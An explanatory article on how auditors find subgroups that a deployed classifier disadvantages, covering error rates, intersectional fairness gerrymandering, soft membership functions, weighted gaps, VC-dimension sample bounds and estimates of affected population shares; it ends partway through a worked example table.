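# How auditors define and find the subgroups a deployed classifier discriminates against

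## What an audit for unknown subgroups has to find

A classifier is a rule that takes recorded facts about a person and returns one of a few labels, usually one of two. A bank's classifier might take an applicant's income and credit history and return "lend" or "refuse". In the notation of the textbook chapter *Classification*, a function *f* maps the observed features *X* to a guess *Ŷ* = *f*(*X*) about a target *Y* that is not yet known, here whether the applicant will repay. Many classifiers first compute a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and then accept everyone who scores above a threshold. A deployed classifier is one that an organisation already uses on real people.

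*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses "audit" broadly, to mean a systematic assessment of an organisation, a system or a process. A company may audit itself, hire an outside firm, or face an auditor it did not choose, such as a regulator or a journalist. Here the word is used more narrowly, to mean examining a fixed classifier's decisions without retraining it. The auditor wants to know whether those decisions disadvantage people on the basis of protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, sex or age on which the law forbids discrimination.

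Auditors often begin with a list of groups to compare. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, requires employers who screen candidates with automated tools to obtain a yearly bias audit, and the city's rules call for selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. In an audit for unknown subgroups, the auditor has no such list and has to discover which subgroups, if any, fare badly. A subgroup is any part of the population defined by a rule, a score or a cluster, whether or not anyone named it in advance.

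### The rates

An audit needs a numerical measure of how badly a subgroup fares. The table below uses invented data to sort 1,000 loan applicants by the classifier's decision and by whether they would have repaid the loan.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 480 | 100 | 580 |
| Refused | 120 | 300 | 420 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The acceptance rate is 580 out of 1,000, or 58%. The false positive rate is the fraction of would-be defaulters the classifier accepts, 100 out of 400, or 25%. The false negative rate is the fraction of good payers it refuses, 120 out of 600, or 20%. These names treat repayment as the "positive" outcome. People who build default predictors often call default the positive, which swaps the two error rates, so an auditor should check the convention before reading other people's figures.

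A score is calibrated if 70% of the people who receive a score of 0.7 go on to repay, and likewise for every other value. A score can be calibrated over the whole population but badly miscalibrated within one part of it, so calibration by group requires the score to be calibrated within each group.

A gap is the difference between one of these rates in a subgroup and the same rate in a stated comparison group. Whether a gap exists, and how large it is, depends on which rate is compared. Suppose that in a second group of 1,000 only 300 would repay, and that the classifier has the same error rates as in the first group. It accepts 240 of the good payers and 175 of the 700 defaulters, so its acceptance rate is 41.5%. That is 16.5 percentage points lower than in the first group, although there is no gap in either error rate. Among the people it accepts, 58% repay in the second group against 83%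 in the first. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) restates the general result that when groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, equal acceptance rates, equal error rates and calibration cannot all hold at once. A subgroup can therefore be called the worst-treated only by a particular rate, and the worst-treated subgroup by acceptance rate may well differ from the worst-treated by false negative rate.

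### What the auditor may hold

Which of these rates an auditor can compute depends on the available data. The most limited individual-level data is a file of past decisions with some attributes of each person, which is enough to compute acceptance rates. Local Law 144 audits mostly work this way, because the rules require data from the tool's actual use and permit test data only where there are too few of those records. The rules also bar inferred demographic data, so the racial comparison excludes candidates who did not report their race.

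An auditor's data need not include every feature the classifier used. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) formally defines an audit in which the auditor receives only each sampled person's protected attributes, true outcome and decision. The auditor may not even know that other features exist, such as consumer data that a credit scoring company has bought. This auditor can establish that a classifier refuses a group without being able to say what in the applications led to the refusals.

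Auditors need true outcomes to calculate error rates. The table above includes them for every applicant, but a real lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Of the four inner cells, it sees only the 480 and the 100. From these it can calculate that 83% of accepted applicants repaid, but not the false positive rate or the false negative rate. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* calls this the selective labels problem. A lender could avoid it by accepting a random sample of applicants regardless of their scores, but organisations rarely do this, partly for ethical reasons. The problem mostly disappears when the classifier replaces a human judgement instead of predicting an event. For example, people can label every comment in a sample as harassment or not, including the ones the classifier let through.

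Query access, also called black-box access, lets auditors choose inputs to submit and read the outputs. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least this much, because the training data, training procedure and architecture can each lead to many different finished models, and only the finished model makes the decisions. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) also call for white-box access to a system's inner workings, such as its weights, and access to documentation, code and data from its development. They ask auditors to disclose what access they had, since readers cannot interpret the result without knowing this.

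Queries help an auditor look for small subgroups, because if the records contain only six elderly applicants from a small minority, the auditor can invent six hundred more. But invented applicants don't show how many such people exist, and a disparity that affects only profiles almost nobody has will harm almost nobody. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) therefore has the auditor choose queries from a pool of real, unlabelled records. It also allows for an owner who alters the answers to hide a disparity. Cen and Alur are more trusting and say an advantage of black-box audits is that the answers match the system's behaviour in practice, but this is true only if the auditor's queries reach the same system that the public deals with.

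Sometimes auditors have no individual records. Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2022), in *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification*, imagine a health insurer that flags customers as at risk of diabetes and publishes only the number flagged in each US state, while government agencies publish the true rate of diabetes there. If the classifier flags 5% of people in a state where 10% have the disease, it must miss at least half of the patients. Sabato and colleagues use constraints of this kind to derive lower bounds on a combined measure of unfairness and error. Aggregates can therefore show that a classifier is unfair or inaccurate, but only with respect to groups for which somebody has published figures, so they are poorly suited to finding a group nobody thought of.

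### Black men and white women

Kearns and colleagues give the standard example of why a list of single attributes is not enough. Suppose a population contains 100 black men, 100 black women, 100 white men and 100 white women, and a classifier accepts all the black men and white women and nobody else. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, so checking sex and race separately shows no disparity, even though the classifier rejects every black woman and every white man.

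| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Both races | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

A classifier can accept 50% of men, 50% of women, 50% of black applicants and 50% of white applicants, yet never accept a black woman or a white man. An auditor who compares only men with women and black with white applicants would miss this, even by comparing error rates. If half the people in each combination of race and gender deserve acceptance, the false negative rate is 50% for women and 50% for black people, but 100% for black women. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to produce a wanted result, and note that it can happen unintentionally. This example is artificial, but they found similar violations when they applied standard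 learning methods to real datasets.

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent bias audits mostly ignore combinations of attributes, and *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) reports that most audits of language models still examine one identity at a time.

An audit of single attributes can partly reveal some badly treated combinations. Suppose instead that the classifier accepts 70% of white men, 50% of black men, 50% of white women and 30% of black women. It then accepts 40% of women against 60% of men, and 40% of black applicants against 60% of white ones. An audit of single attributes would detect both 20-point gaps but miss the larger one, since black women are 40 points behind white men. In this second case the two disadvantages add up. In the first, neither attribute shows a disadvantage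 on its own, and the whole effect lies in the interaction, meaning the part of a combination's treatment that the separate attributes do not predict.

Rahul and colleagues show that auditors easily confuse additive effects with interactions. Auditors often report intersectional bias whenever a combination of identities fares worse than each identity alone, but adding the separate disadvantages is enough to produce that result. The researchers built 150 synthetic datasets with no interactions, and this criterion, combined with a common significance test, flagged an average of 66 of the 738 combinations in each. Those flags are mistakes if the auditor claims that the identities interact. But an auditor looking for people the classifier turns away has found them if a group's acceptance rate is 30%, whether or not the identities interact. The distinction matters mainly for explaining how the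 gap arose.

### Why nobody can list every combination

Checking every combination of attributes is easy with two attributes, but the number of combinations grows exponentially as attributes are added. Ten attributes with three values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, because each attribute can be fixed at one of its three values or left out. (One of these combinations leaves out every attribute and is just the whole population.) *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) counts the same way for two-valued attributes and gets 3 to the power of the number of attributes. In the ten-attribute example, an audit of single attributes covers only 30 groups, and adding every pair brings in another 405.

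Even a modest list of attributes can produce a large number of groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) combines three yes-or-no attributes with a three-valued gender variable, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which gives 2,592 groups before age is included. Each of these groups specifies all six attributes. If groups can also be defined by only some of the attributes, the total rises to about 14,000.

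A computer can easily calculate a million averages, but the number of groups soon becomes too large, because each additional three-valued attribute multiplies it by four and twenty of them yield about a trillion groups. Well before that point, the groups contain too few people. Ten three-valued attributes produce 59,049 groups with every attribute fixed, so a file of 100,000 people holds fewer than two per group on average. The acceptance rate of a group of one is either 0% or 100%, which is almost no evidence of how the classifier treats people of that kind.

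Kearns and colleagues are less worried about the statistics. They point out that the number of records needed to estimate all the groups at once grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, and they see computation as the real obstacle. The two positions are compatible because they concern different quantities. A large file gives a good estimate of the fraction of the whole population that is both in a given group and accepted, but not of the acceptance rate inside a group with a dozen members.

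An auditor who tested each of the million groups at the customary 5% level would find around 50,000 significant differences by chance, even if the classifier treated every group identically. Even a complete list of groups would include only those defined by attributes in the file. In the Dutch student grant case, for example, the risk profile disproportionately singled out students with a migration background, although it did not use that attribute.

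An auditor cannot replace the list of groups with a demand for equal treatment of every conceivable set of people. Kearns and colleagues explain that any classifier that makes mistakes is maximally unfair to the set of people it got wrong, and any classifier that refuses anyone has an acceptance rate of zero among the people it refused. Even the best classifier imaginable has such sets, so finding one does not show that a classifier discriminates. The auditor therefore has to commit beforehand to a candidate family, the set of all subgroups that the search may return. The family should be broad enough to include black women but too restricted to include "everyone who was refused".

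### The order of work

The auditor therefore begins by defining what form a subgroup may take, which rate to measure its treatment by, and which group to compare it with.

The audit also has to measure a subgroup's size, because a gap means little without knowing how many people it affects. Researchers disagree about how much size should count. Kearns and colleagues multiply a group's gap by its share of the population and tolerate any product below a chosen threshold. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the small minorities that most need protection. At a threshold of 0.01, a group making up less than 1% of the population has practically no protection, however badly the classifier treats it.

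The auditor then searches the candidate family for the subgroup with the largest disparity, using a method that avoids checking every subgroup. The disparity found is large partly because the search selects for large disparities, so the auditor needs to test it separately. Software has begun to separate these two steps. For example, the Python toolkit *humancompatible.detect* (2025) has one function for finding the most affected subgroup and another for checking whether a particular subgroup's disparity is within a tolerance.

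The auditor's last step is to interpret the result. A gap that survives testing may have a lawful explanation, or it may affect a group that a court declines to recognise, as happened to the black women who sued General Motors in the 1970s. A search that finds no gap also needs interpreting, because it rules out only gaps that the data could reveal, in the chosen rate and within the chosen family of subgroups.

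## Writing a subgroup as a membership function

For a computer to search for a subgroup, the auditor has to express it in a form the computer can evaluate for each person, usually a membership function. This function takes a person's recorded attributes *x* and returns a number. Kearns and colleagues use hard membership functions *g*(*x*), which return 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. For black women, *g*(*x*) = 1 if the record gives race as black and sex as female. A soft membership function *m*(*x*) can return any value from 0 to 1, so a person may count as 0.8 of a member.

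Definitions of fairness often extend easily to soft memberships. Multicalibration, for instance, requires a score to be calibrated within every subgroup in a family. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) defines it for functions with values from 0 to 1, with hard memberships as the typical case.

### Share, rate and gap

The average of a hard membership over the population is the fraction of people who belong, because it is an average of zeros and ones. For a soft membership the same average gives the share. Write E for an average over the population and *D*(*X*) for the decision, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal. Then:

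share = E[*m*(*X*)]

acceptance rate in the subgroup = E[*m*(*X*)*D*(*X*)] / E[*m*(*X*)]

Each person counts towards the rate in proportion to their membership. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses the same kind of ratio for other measures of performance, so an auditor can replace acceptances with errors to get the subgroup's error rate. The following example uses five invented applicants.

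| Applicant | Membership | Decision | Membership × decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2.3 | 3 | 0.6 |

The share is 2.3 / 5 = 0.46. The subgroup's acceptance rate is 0.6 / 2.3, or about 0.26, compared with 0.60 for all five applicants. The gap is about 0.34, and the weighted gap, the share times the gap, is about 0.16.

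The weighted gap can be computed without dividing. If membership and acceptance were unrelated, E[*m*(*X*)*D*(*X*)] would equal 0.46 × 0.60 = 0.276. It actually equals 0.6 / 5 = 0.12, so the weighted gap is the difference, 0.156. This is the absolute value of the covariance between membership and decision. Němeček and colleagues describe the weighted gap of a hard subgroup as a departure from independence.

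The covariance of two quantities between 0 and 1 is never larger than 0.25, so a weighted gap of 0.16 is big, and a tolerance of 0.05 is much looser than it looks. The people outside the subgroup have the same weighted gap as the people inside it, so the auditor has to check which side has the lower acceptance rate. Replacing each membership with one minus itself gives the rest of the applicants a share of 0.54, an acceptance rate of 0.89 and the same weighted gap of 0.156.

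The subgroup's gap also depends on the comparison group. It is 0.63 when the subgroup is compared with everyone outside it, nearly twice as large as when it is compared with everybody. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that this choice usually makes little difference, especially for a small group. That is true for a group that makes up 2% of the file, which hardly affects the overall average, but not for one that makes up nearly half.

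An auditor could round each fractional membership to 0 or 1, but the weighted gap would then depend on how borderline applicants are rounded. If only applicants above 0.5 count, the subgroup is applicants 1 and 2, its acceptance rate is zero and the weighted gap rises to 0.24. If applicant 3 also counts, the acceptance rate is one third and the weighted gap is 0.16. In a real file, one borderline applicant would matter less, but hundreds near the cut-off would still matter.

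### What a fraction of a member can be

The formulas work in the same way whatever the 0.9 stands for, but the conclusion an auditor may draw from them does not.

Often the fraction expresses uncertainty about a real attribute. Applicant 1 either is Hispanic or is not, and 0.9 is the auditor's probability that they are, perhaps estimated from a surname and an address. The subgroup's expected size is 2.3, but its true size is a whole number, and asking the applicants would replace each fraction with 0 or 1. The formula for the rate can then be wrong even if every probability is correct. Suppose two people each have a 0.5 probability of belonging to the subgroup, only one of them does, and the classifier accepts only the other. The formula gives an acceptance rate of 50%, but the subgroup's actual rate is zero.

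A fraction can also measure how well someone or something fits a description. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for kinds of images on which an object detector fails. They give a description such as "bicycle at night" to a model that handles both pictures and text, and calculate a score from the relative weight the model puts on answering yes or no. A picture taken at dusk might score 0.5, and no further fact about it would settle whether it was taken at night. Zhang and colleagues prefer such scores to hard groups, which they consider too sensitive to noise, and they check whether errors become more common as the score rises. They describe the score as both a degree of fit and a probability. This mixing is common, so an auditor who borrows a method has to work out which one its numbers represent.

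The fraction may instead refer to a latent component, an unobserved cluster in a statistical model. Such a mixture model assumes that every record came from one of several clusters, each with its own typical features. If two clusters are equally large and an applicant's features are three times as likely under one as under the other, the applicant's membership in the more likely cluster is 0.75. Unlike uncertainty about a real attribute, this can't be resolved by asking the applicant, and refitting the model with a different number of clusters changes the answer. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) fits a mixture of this kind to image features and separately requires that a person can recognise what the members of a cluster have in common.

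Some fractions have none of these meanings and are used only to make a search easier. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (Xu and Vreeken, 2026) searches for hard rules, such as "aged 45 to 55". A computer can't easily improve a hard rule by small steps, because moving a boundary slightly usually changes nobody's membership. The method therefore starts with blurred boundaries and sharpens them during the search by lowering a setting called the temperature. By its formula, a 44-year-old has a membership of 0.43 at a temperature of 5, 0.27 at 1 and practically zero at 0.1. Xu and Vreeken interpret these values as probabilities of belonging, although there is no uncertainty about whether a 44-year-old is aged 45 to 55.

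Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, similarly give each record a weight between 0 and 1 to make the calculation easier. They prove that, under certain conditions, there is an equally good solution that uses only zeros and ones. Each weight belongs to an individual record and is not a function of its features, so the weights can't be used to decide whether a new record is in the group. To apply a discovered group to new data, they train another model to recognise its members.

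### The subpopulation behind a soft membership

A soft membership function always defines a proper subpopulation, meaning a smaller population with its own mix of people. The group therefore has an acceptance rate even if someone counts as only half a member.

Let *P*(*x*) be the fraction of the population with attributes *x*, and let *a* be the share, which has to lie strictly between 0 and 1. Define two new populations:

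*Q*(*x*) = *m*(*x*)*P*(*x*) / *a*

*Q′*(*x*) = (1 − *m*(*x*))*P*(*x*) / (1 − *a*)

Each adds up to 1, because *a* is the average of *m*. Multiply *Q* by *a* and *Q′* by 1 − *a*, add the two, and the memberships cancel:

*aQ* + (1 − *a*)*Q′* = *mP* + (1 − *m*)*P* = *P*

The whole population *P* is thus a mixture of the subpopulation *Q*, in proportion *a*, and a remainder *Q′*. In the example, each applicant makes up 20% of *P*, while applicants 1 to 5 make up about 39%, 35%, 22%, 4% and 0% of *Q*. The classifier accepts applicants 3, 4 and 5, who together make up 26% of *Q*, the same acceptance rate the formula gave.

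Conversely, if *Q* satisfies *P* = *aQ* + (1 − *a*)*Q′*, then the function *m*(*x*) = *aQ*(*x*)/*P*(*x*) lies between 0 and 1 and has average *a*, so it is a soft membership. Jeong and Namkoong (2020) define subpopulations by this equation in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* to ask how badly a treatment could work in any subpopulation above a minimum share.

*Q* alone does not determine the share, however. If the auditor multiplies all five memberships by 10/9, so that applicant 1 becomes a full member, *Q* and the acceptance rate stay the same, but the share rises from 0.46 to 0.51 and the weighted gap from 0.16 to 0.17. The rescaled numbers would be wrong if memberships are probabilities of a real attribute, but if they are degrees of fit, only convention fixes the scale. A statement such as "46% of applicants are affected" then depends partly on how somebody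 designed the score.

### Share times gap

Kearns and colleagues define fairness towards a whole family of subgroups at once. A classifier satisfies their condition for acceptance rates if, for every *g* in the family,

Pr[*g*(*X*) = 1] × |Pr[*D*(*X*) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*X*) = 1 | *g*(*X*) = 1]| ≤ *γ*

where the vertical bar inside a probability means "among those for whom". The first factor is the share, the second is the gap from the overall acceptance rate, and *γ* is a tolerance that the auditor chooses. In their example of the black men and white women, black women have a share of 0.25 and a gap of 0.5. Their weighted gap is 0.125, so the classifier violates the condition for any smaller *γ*. Because the gap enters as an absolute value, a group that the classifier favours can violate the condition too.

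For false positives, the gap is the difference in false positive rates, and the share is Pr[*g*(*X*) = 1, *Y* = 0], the fraction of the population that belongs to the group and has a negative true outcome. Take again the 1,000 loan applicants with 400 would-be defaulters and a false positive rate of 25%. Suppose a group of 200 applicants contains 50 of the defaulters, and the classifier accepts 25 of those 50. The group's false positive rate is 50%, so the gap is 0.25. The share is 50/1,000, not 200/1,000, because only the group's defaulters count toward it. The weighted gap is therefore 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125.

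Němeček and colleagues show that an auditor can get the same number by keeping only the people with negative outcomes, calculating the ordinary weighted gap in acceptance among them, and multiplying it by their share of the population. In the example, this is 0.125 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.0125. Software written to search for gaps in acceptance can therefore also search for gaps in false positives. The same method works for false negatives if the auditor keeps only the people who would repay.

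Kearns and colleagues call a subgroup whose weighted gap exceeds *γ* a certificate of unfairness. Finding one may be very hard, but checking it is easy, because anyone with the data can apply *g* to each record and recompute two rates and a share. Their auditing algorithm either returns a certificate or reports that the classifier is fair. It uses two tolerances, such as 0.02 and 0.01. If some group in the family has a weighted gap above 0.02, the algorithm must, with high probability, return a group whose weighted gap is above 0.01. If no group's weighted gap exceeds 0.01, it must answer "fair". If the largest weighted gap falls between the two tolerances, it may do either. A "fair" answer therefore applies only to the chosen family and tolerances, while a certificate is evidence of unfairness by itself. Cherian and Candès use "certify" in nearly the opposite sense. They certify a group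 when they can show that the model performs adequately on it, and "flag" a group when it does not.

Like Himmelreich and colleagues, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) object to multiplying by the share. In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, they give the example of a classifier that gives the favourable outcome to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority has share *p*, its weighted gap is 0.7 × *p* × (1 − *p*). With the same treatment of minority applicants, this gap is 0.175 when the minority is half of the population but about 0.007 when it is 1%, which is within a tolerance of 0.01.

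Foulds and colleagues instead limit the ratio between the two groups' rates, which is eight to one whatever the size of the minority. But auditors have to estimate that ratio from data, and a group with six members gives a very poor estimate. Foulds and colleagues stabilize the estimates with a statistical prior, which in effect adds imaginary records to each group. Němeček and colleagues warn that with many protected attributes, the strength of this prior determines the result. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* also drops the weight, and declares a violation when a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the gap is zero.

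I think the objection succeeds against the weighted gap as a definition of fairness but not as a search tool. Kearns and colleagues defend the weight because statistical estimation requires it, which is no reason to believe that a small group's mistreatment matters less. An auditor can search by weighted gap and still report the unweighted gap of each subgroup found, along with the smallest population share at which the search could have detected a subgroup.

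### Why the family has to be limited

Without a limited candidate family, the subgroup with the largest weighted gap is the set of people the classifier refused. Among the five applicants, this is applicants 1 and 2, with a share of 0.4, an acceptance rate of zero and a weighted gap of 0.24. No other membership function on these five people, hard or soft, gives a larger value. The largest weighted gap is the same for any classifier that accepts 60% of applicants, including one that accepts them by lottery. It depends only on the overall acceptance rate, so it gives no information about discrimination.

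Error rates have the same problem, but with misclassified people instead of refused ones. Kearns and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its data instead of ones that will recur.

Requiring *g* to depend only on protected attributes helps, but it isn't enough. If the file contains exact dates of birth, nearly every record is unique, and some complicated function of birth date and sex will pick out precisely the people refused in a lottery. Among next year's applicants, that function would select people who fare no worse than anyone else. By contrast, if a classifier accepts only black men and white women, a short description in terms of race and sex covers everyone it refuses, and will still do so next year. A subgroup may coincide with the refused applicants, provided that it comes from a family too simple to fit every possible set of refusals.

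### How many records the search needs

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is a precise measure of how simple a family of membership functions is. A family shatters a set of people if, for every way of dividing them into members and non-members, some function in the family produces that division. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family shatters.

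The family "everyone older than *t*", with any cut-off *t*, has VC dimension 1. It shatters a single person, since a low cut-off includes them and a high one excludes them, but it can't shatter two people, because no cut-off includes the younger and excludes the older. Age bands with a lower and an upper limit have VC dimension 2, because no band includes the youngest and oldest of three people of different ages but excludes the one in between. Shattering *k* people requires 2ᵏ different functions, so the 4¹⁰ = 2²⁰ combinations of ten three-valued attributes have a VC dimension of at most 20, even though there are over a million of them. The family of all possible subgroups has infinite VC dimension if the possible attribute values are unlimited.

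Kearns and colleagues use this quantity to bound the error of an audit. Let *d* be the VC dimension of the family and *n* the number of records, drawn at random from the population. For a fixed classifier, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the weighted gap in the sample differs from the true one, for every subgroup in the family at once, by at most an amount of the order of

√((*d* log *n* + log(1/*δ*)) / *n*)

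Ignoring constants and logarithms, the auditor therefore needs roughly *d*/*ε*² records to get the error down to *ε*, where *d* is the VC dimension. With *d* = 20 and *ε* = 0.01, that is about 200,000 records. Doubling *d* doubles the requirement, and halving *ε* quadruples it. The guarantee assumes the auditor chose the family before looking at the data.

The bound applies to the weighted gap because the unweighted gap is hard to estimate for small groups. An error of 0.01 in the weighted gap corresponds to an error of about 5 percentage points in the unweighted gap for a group with a 20% share, and 100 points for a group with a 1% share. For the smaller group, the bound is too loose to show how the classifier treats its members.

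VC dimension in this form applies to hard memberships. Cherian and Candès note that it is finite for most interpretable families, such as intervals, rectangles and linear thresholds. They also extend their guarantees to certain families of smooth weighting functions with infinite VC dimension. A soft family can therefore still work, but it needs some other restriction, such as a limit on how sharply the function can vary.

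### Rules, linear thresholds and soft scores

The simplest membership functions in common use are rules that join conditions with "and", such as "black and female and over 60". Anyone can read such a rule and tell who falls under it. The rule cannot join different attributes with "or", and continuous attributes must be divided into bands. Němeček and colleagues consider this division a minor drawback, since most protected attributes are already discrete and others have natural boundaries, such as the age of 40 in American employment law.

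A linear threshold gives each attribute a weight, adds up the weights for each person and includes everyone whose total reaches a cut-off. Once the attributes are in yes-or-no form, every "and" rule can be written this way. For example, the rule "black and female" gives one point for each attribute and requires two points. Linear thresholds can also define groups that no single "and" rule can, such as everyone with at least two of three characteristics: being over 60, disabled or foreign-born. Each characteristic gets one point, and the cut-off is two. Kearns and colleagues search the family of linear thresholds in an experiment with 18 protected attributes, where the family's VC dimension is 19.

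Němeček and colleagues prefer rules because they want to identify the one group that is worst off, and a linear threshold can return a union of parts of several groups. The larger family of linear thresholds is also hard to search. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) prove in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a useful audit of general linear thresholds, even when the attributes follow a bell curve.

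No linear threshold can pick out exactly the group made up of black women and white men. White men score zero points, so the cut-off must be zero or lower to include them. To exclude black men and white women, the points for "black" and for "female" must each be below the cut-off, and therefore negative. Black women receive both, so their total is lower still and they are excluded too. An audit using linear thresholds can find black women or white men separately, each with a weighted gap of 0.125, but not the combined group, whose weighted gap is 0.25.

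A soft score keeps information that a cut-off discards. A linear threshold treats someone just below the cut-off and someone far below it as equally non-members, whereas a soft score can give them 0.45 and 0.02. Soft scores therefore suit cases where the protected attribute is uncertain or the group has no sharp boundary. But a score alone doesn't determine who is in the group, so a regulator who wants to notify the people affected still needs a cut-off. A score that rises steadily with a weighted sum of attributes also cannot rank both black women and white men above black men and white women. A more flexible model could, but its VC dimension or equivalent would be larger, so the auditor would need more records to distinguish its findings from chance.

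## Estimating what share of the population is affected

"The classifier affects 10% of people" may mean that 10% belong to a subgroup that an audit found, regardless of how the classifier treated each of them, or that the classifier treats 10% differently from a baseline. An auditor may also report 10% as the smallest share for which the classifier performs acceptably on every subgroup at least that large. These numbers can differ widely for the same classifier, and estimating them requires different data.

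### Counting the members of a subgroup

The share of a found subgroup is the average of its membership function, so the auditor estimates it by averaging over the *n* records in the file:

estimated share *â* = (*m*(*x*₁) + … + *m*(*x*ₙ)) / *n*

For a hard subgroup, the estimated share *â* is the fraction of the *n* records that match the rule. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is √(*â*(1 − *â*)/*n*). If 300 of 10,000 records match, the estimated share is 3% with a standard error of 0.17 percentage points, so the true share probably lies between 2.7% and 3.3%. For a soft subgroup, the variance of the memberships replaces *â*(1 − *â*) in the formula and is never larger than it.

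Rates inside the subgroup are harder to estimate than its share of the population, because only its members' records can be used. The standard error that Himmelreich and colleagues use for a group's rate *r* is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*_G), where *n*_G is the number of members in the file. If the classifier accepts 30% of the 300 members, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points, about fifteen times that of the share. Both formulas assume that the auditor chose the rule before looking at these records, and the uncertainty is greater if the auditor found the rule by searching them.

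A standard error covers only random variation, not systematic differences between the file and the population the classifier is used on. Suppose a subgroup makes up 10% of applicants, but its members are half as likely as other applicants to appear in the file. Its share of the file is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90), or 5.3%, and collecting more records in the same way only estimates that 5.3% more precisely. Such distortions can be large. Jeong and Namkoong point out that in more than 10,000 cancer trials funded by the US National Cancer Institute, less than 5% of participants were non-white.

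The acceptance rate inside the subgroup may be right if recorded and missing members are accepted at the same rate, but the weighted gap will be wrong because it includes the subgroup's share of the population. In this example, the weighted gap falls by almost half.

An auditor who knows the make-up of the real population can reweight the file. Suppose men make up 70% of the file but only half of all applicants, and a rule matches 2% of the men and 10% of the women in the file. The raw share is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%. Weighting each sex by its true share gives 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%. This correction assumes that women in the file match the rule as often as women outside it, and it can't account for kinds of people who are missing from the file. The weights also have to reflect the people the classifier is used on, so census figures would be wrong for a lender whose applicants are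 younger than the general public.

### Counting the people treated differently

Suppose a classifier wrongly refuses 60% of good payers in one town and 20% elsewhere. Everyone in the town belongs to a badly treated subgroup, but the classifier would have refused some of them wherever they lived. *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics* (Sabato and Yom-Tov, 2026) estimates how many people the difference in treatment affects.

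Their standard of fairness is equalised odds, which requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. They take the people in a group who share a true outcome, such as the town's good payers, and describe the classifier's predictions for them as a mixture. A fraction 1 − *η* receive a baseline treatment common to all groups, and the remaining fraction *η* receive some other treatment. If *b* is the baseline error rate, *r* the group's error rate and *s* the error rate among the people treated differently, then

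*r* = (1 − *η*)*b* + *ηs*

The auditor doesn't know *s*, but it has to lie between 0 and 1. The group's error rate *r* therefore lies between (1 − *η*)*b* and (1 − *η*)*b* + *η*, and solving for the smallest possible *η* gives

*η*(*b*, *r*) = 1 − *r*/*b* if *r* < *b*

*η*(*b*, *r*) = 1 − (1 − *r*)/(1 − *b*) if *r* > *b*

*η*(*b*, *r*) = 0 if *r* = *b*

For the town, *b* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.6, so *η* = 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If half of the good payers face the baseline 20% risk of refusal and the classifier refuses all the others, it refuses 10% + 50% = 60% of good payers overall. A favoured town with an error rate of 5% would have *η* = 1 − 0.05/0.2 = 0.75, because at most a quarter of its good payers can face a 20% risk of refusal. These fractions are minimums, and they don't identify which individuals the classifier treated differently.

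Nobody observes the baseline either, so Sabato and Yom-Tov choose the one that leaves the fewest people treated differently:

unfairness = Σ_y min_b Σ_g *w*_g *π*_g^y *η*(*b*, *r*_g^y)

Here *w*_g is group *g*'s share of the population, *π*_g^y is the fraction of the group with true outcome *y*, and *r*_g^y is the error rate among those people. Each true outcome has its own baseline. Between one group's error rate and the next, the sum is a concave function of *b*, so it is lowest at an end of that interval. To find the minimum, the auditor therefore only has to try each group's error rate, plus 0 and 1.

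Sabato and Yom-Tov give an example with two equally large regions. In the left region, 30% of people are truly positive and the classifier labels 50% positive. In the right region, both figures are 70%. Many sets of error rates fit these percentages, including the following two.

| | Left region | Right region | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-error solution: false positive rate | 2/7 | 0 | |
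| Lowest-error solution: false negative rate | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Fair solution: false positive rate | 35% | 35% | |
| Fair solution: false negative rate | 15% | 15% | 25% |

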